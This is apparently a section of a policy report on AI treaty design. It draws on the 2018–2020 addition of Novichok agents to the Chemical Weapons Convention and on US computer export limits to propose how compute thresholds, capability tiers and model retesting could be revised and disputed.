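Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because that would have exposed intelligence sources and publicised a new class of weapon. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, considered the subject in 2011 but had no information they could verify. This changed only when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

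The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a slow route for amending the treaty and a faster one for technical changes, including all changes to the schedules. An amendment fails if any state votes against it, and if it passes, every state that voted for it must ratify it. On the faster route, the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it. The recommendation stands unless a state objects within a further 90 days. An approved change normally enters into force 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

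| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose to list two families of Novichok agents | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General issues his evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference of all parties adopts the change | 407 |
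| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change enters into force | 600 |

These are Kelle's dates, except for the last two, which come from the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Costanzi and Koblentz date the proposal nine days later.

The procedure would have taken at most about 360 days without Russia's objection, which added about 240 days because the proposal then had to wait for the next annual conference. Russia could not veto the change, since the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. An AI treaty could copy the faster route by putting both lists in a technical annex. It should also let parties decide on an objection within weeks, by a remote vote if necessary.

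It should also let the technical body start the procedure. In April 2018, Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change to the schedules, and Italy wanted the OPCW's staff to help propose measures. Kelle notes that only a member state's formal request could start the process, and six months passed before a state made one.

Two of the new entries cover large families of Novichok agents, but a third names a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that a state could develop unlisted close relatives of that compound. In August, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted agent. According to the OPCW's analysis, as reported by Kelle, the agent's structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Using it was still illegal because the Convention also bans unlisted poisons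 intended as weapons.

An AI treaty that defined a tier by a score on one named test would leave a similar gap. The treaty should define each tier by what a model enables someone to do, such as making a known pathogen without expert help, and let the technical body choose the tests. That body can then replace a test that leaks into training data without the parties renegotiating the tier.

### How the United States raised its limits on computer exports

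The United States has long experience revising a numerical limit on computing. In the 1990s, it rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required a licence to export the faster ones to many countries. The table gives the limits for the group that included China, India and Russia.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
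|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in just over six years, or about 2.1-fold a year, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999, Apple used the export rules to advertise a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer. A 1997 law required the president to report to Congress any increase in the level at which exporters had to give notice of a sale, and the increase could take effect only 180 days after the report. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

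Official reviewers criticized both the evidence and the metric. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 1998 that the study behind the 1995 decision lacked empirical support for its main conclusions. In 2000, the GAO called the controls ineffective, partly because a buyer could link several permitted machines into a more powerful one. In 2002, it found that the government had not adequately justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The government replaced the metric in 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit floating-point operations per second and gives vector processors three times the weight of others. The first limit under the new metric was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which later rules raised.

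An AI compute threshold would have to be lowered over time, which is much harder politically than raising the export limits was. Each increase in those limits freed companies from paperwork, so manufacturers pressed for the next one. Lowering a compute threshold puts new duties on developers who planned their work around the old figure, and nobody gains commercially from asking for it. Computer makers lost sales and complained when the US government was late to raise the limits, but developers who benefit from a treaty body's delay will stay silent. The body therefore needs a duty to act on specified evidence, since it cannot count on outside pressure.

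The metric will probably become outdated too. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and an operation at low precision does less work than one at 16 bits. The European Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues count the total or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Neither rule will necessarily suit the chips and methods of 2030, so the technical body should be able to change the unit as well as the number. When it changes the unit, it should recalculate the figures for every model it has tested so that it can still compare new models with old ones and measure the catch-up rate.

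### Powers to change the line in current texts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the European Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when necessary. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, which either can extend by three more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of the quick revision that AI needs. But the AI Act has no automatic formula for updates, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes. The fast procedure also helps little when the Commission doesn't have to begin it by a particular date, and the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 2026.

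The same paper reports that Erben and others recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That could make sense for the Act, which targets the most advanced models of the day. In a treaty with fixed tiers, raising the threshold would add to the error that better algorithms cause.

From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update certain definitions, including that of a frontier model. The department cannot change the threshold in that definition; the legislature would have to pass another law.

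The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the fastest change. The Director-General of its technical body can immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each council member has a veto, and the first members would be the United States and China. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapses.

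| Text | Who can start a change | Who can stop it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | Any state party | The conference of all parties, after an objection | A recommended change is approved after 90 days |
| AI Act | European Commission | European Parliament or Council of the EU | An adopted change takes effect after three months |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | Legislature or governor | The old threshold remains |
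| MIRI draft | Director-General | Either the United States or China | An emergency change lapses after 30 days |

The last column matters most for a threshold that has to keep falling. A state that wants to stop a recommended change has to act under the chemical procedure, but only has to withhold its approval under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes them equally hard to tighten. At a 16-fold catch-up rate, an unchanged threshold becomes four times looser every six months.

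The draft also provides for model tests that inform revisions of the thresholds. These tests could show its technical body how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, including any gains from new prompting methods. However, the tests apply to declared training runs, and developers need not declare runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body would therefore receive no routine evidence about the smallest models, which are the first to show that a threshold is too high. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, are too infrequent to make up for this, and Scher and colleagues themselves say the interval may need to be shorter.

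### A review that starts with a test result

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would measure performance with a broad set of tests, because tests for known dangers cannot account for every risk, and they would add a substantial safety margin. Broad tests are cheap enough to run on many models and would give early warning. But the compute needed for general ability may fall faster or slower than the compute needed for help with a biological weapon, so broad tests are best used to choose the margin. A mandatory review should begin when testers confirm that a model below the threshold is in a listed tier, because this shows that the threshold has failed for that tier.

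The review could run as follows.

1. On day 0, testers confirm the tier. Its duties apply to that model immediately, whatever happens to the line.
2. By day 14, auditors check the developer's declared compute, and a second institute in another country repeats the decisive tests.
3. By day 30, the technical body publishes the verified compute, explains why the model needed so little, and decides whether to lower the line. A lower line applies at once to training runs that have not started.
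4. By day 90, the parties may reject the new line by a two-thirds majority. If they do not, it becomes permanent.
5. By day 180, developers declare finished models that fall between the old line and the new one.

At the 16-fold rate, the thirty days before the new line applies cost a factor of about 1.3, which a tenfold margin easily absorbs.

The audit comes early because an understated compute figure would distort the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing rules it surveys rely on self-reported figures. If a developer claimed 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 10^25, the body might lower the compute threshold a hundredfold for everyone when it should have penalised that developer.

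The right remedy depends on why the figure is low. If developers in general have found better methods, many can soon repeat the result, and the body should lower the line. If one developer distilled a narrow specialist from a listed teacher with 10^21 FLOP, the body should leave the line where it is, because a line low enough to cover the specialist would be unenforceable, and concentrate on the teacher and the declarations of parent models. If the model reached the tier only because testers gave it far more computation per task than before, the body should first retest larger models under the same conditions, since some of them may be in the tier too.

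A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they need some predictability. The body could let a run already under way continue under the old rules if the developer submits the finished model for screening. Except in emergencies, it could announce changes on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter.

Raising the line should take longer than lowering it. A line that stays too low for six months costs developers money and takes up testers' time, but the body can correct it afterwards. If the body raises the line by mistake, a developer may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

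### Retesting when a tier changes

The parties may add, remove or redefine a tier. Any of these changes can make old test results misleading, and the amount of work that follows depends on the change.

If the body changes only the pass mark, it can often reclassify models from its records. For example, if the requirement drops from five successes to one, a model that completed a simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts enters the tier. To do this, the body has to keep the result of every attempt, the settings and the model version, not just whether the model passed.

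A new inference budget or new tools require rerunning the old tasks, and a new task requires a new test. The body cannot do this for hundreds of models at once, so it should begin with open-weight models and those with the most users, then test those that came closest to the old pass mark.

The tests have to be ready when the new definition takes effect, and the OPCW had some difficulty with this. Its laboratories identify chemicals by comparing samples with a central database of reference measurements. Kelle cites decisions of March 2021 and March 2022 that added validated data on the newly listed agents, the second 21 months after the listing. If the danger were urgent, an AI testing body might also list a new tier before validated tests were ready, but it should then publish an interim test and treat the results as provisional. Otherwise two institutes could reach opposite conclusions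 about the same model, and its developer would have good grounds for an appeal.

A clearance should also expire, for example after a year or when the tier changes, so that a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a test that no longer measures the hazard. New duties would begin with the new result, so nobody would face a penalty for having followed the earlier one.

### Models already in use

When the Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1, some laboratories may already have been working with them, for instance to develop medical treatments. The Convention set no explicit deadlines for this situation, so the OPCW adapted its existing rules to four cases.

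| Situation on 7 June 2020 | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| Declared facility, already working with the chemicals | Report any changes to the facility by 2 October 2020; work could continue |
| Undeclared facility, already working with them | Declare the facility by 2 October 2020 if the work was to continue in 2021; accept an inspection soon afterwards |
| Declared facility, planning to start | Give 180 days' notice of any changes to the facility |
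| Undeclared facility, planning to start | Declare the facility 180 days before operations begin |

The OPCW did not make anyone stop work for 180 days, and the first annual report of past activities covered the new chemicals only from 7 June. If inspectors found such work before that report was due, they recorded it for future monitoring, without legal consequences for the state.

An AI treaty could use the same distinction between continuing existing work and starting new work. A hospital that already relies on a newly listed model could keep using it while the developer adds safeguards, but a company planning a new service would need approval first. The chemical timetable, however, gave states 180 days' notice and then nearly four more months to declare existing work. A developer who learned that its model would soon be listed could publish the weights in that time, and no later rule could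 undo the release. The ban on releasing or transferring weights must therefore begin when testers confirm the tier, even if the other duties begin months later.

Another gap in the chemical rules was that states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of the institute at Shikhany, where the Soviet Union reportedly developed the Novichok agents. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site, and if it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare it. A developer could likewise withdraw a model from sale shortly before the listing and keep a copy of the weights. The duty to declare should cover every model that existed when the review began, including retired ones, and developers should state where all known copies are.

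Most of these duties have little effect on a model whose weights are already public. The authority can order hosting sites to remove the download and cloud companies to stop offering the model, which makes it harder for casual users to find. It can also require anyone who trains the model further to register. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which would stop a large upgrade. But that limit is about 125 times the compute DeepSeek used to distill its 32-billion-parameter student, so a small group could stay under it and still make the model considerably more dangerous.

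Listing such a model is useful mainly as a warning. Software companies can look for the flaws it can exploit, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening. But if the body announces that anyone can download a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, potential attackers also learn which one to choose. The Western governments that kept quiet about Novichok agents faced a similar choice. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the MIRI draft keeps details of test results secret unless the Director-General considers disclosure necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A treaty that lists more ordinary hazards needs a lower bar for disclosure. The body could brief governments and the affected industries first, then publish the result after a fixed period, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

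### Why states would dispute the results

A listing would burden the country whose company made the model and might benefit its competitors. The Novichok case shows how a state may respond. Russia, which the UK had accused of the attack, submitted its own package of five additions six weeks after the joint proposal. One covered carbamates, which the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The OPCW's staff judged that another did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Executive Council rejected the whole package. Kelle reports that when Russia blocked the joint proposal that April, Burundi formally contested the rejection of Russia's package.

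Russia then offered to merge the two proposals, but the other three sponsors refused. Russia dropped the disputed element in September, and the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The bargaining took time but improved the list, since the carbamates are highly toxic and belonged on it. A treaty body should likewise expect a state whose model faces listing to demand tests of its rivals' models. It can grant the request where there is evidence, but it should decide each case separately, so that no state can hold up one listing to obtain another.

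States would also argue about the tests. The developer's government might claim that the testers used too large an inference budget or had removed safeguards that ordinary users could not remove. A rival government might press for a lower pass mark to catch a competitor's model. The body can prevent some of these arguments by fixing the test conditions before it knows which models they will affect.

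The Salisbury investigation is a useful precedent for the rest. An OPCW team collected its own samples, several designated laboratories analysed them independently, and their results matched the UK's. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical without naming a culprit or even calling it a Novichok. For a disputed AI model, institutes in two or three countries could run the same tests on the same weights and report only whether the model reached the tier. They would not address whether the developer had distilled someone else's model, because that would draw them into a commercial and diplomatic dispute that has no bearing on the hazard.

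This requires access that a state may be reluctant to grant. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties can access models they did not train only if the owner agrees. The United States and China would receive all the technical body's information, while other parties might see only a summary of the test results. A third country would then have to trust a finding against its own company without being able to check it. The body could let that country's experts watch the tests at a secure site, without letting them take away a copy of a rival's model or the private test questions.

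Deadlines limit how long a dispute can last. In the same draft, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to clarify the matter, compared with ten under the chemical treaty. If a state refuses to supply a model for retesting by the deadline, the original result should stand. A model should also remain in its tier during an appeal. Otherwise, every developer would have a reason to appeal and release the weights before the decision.
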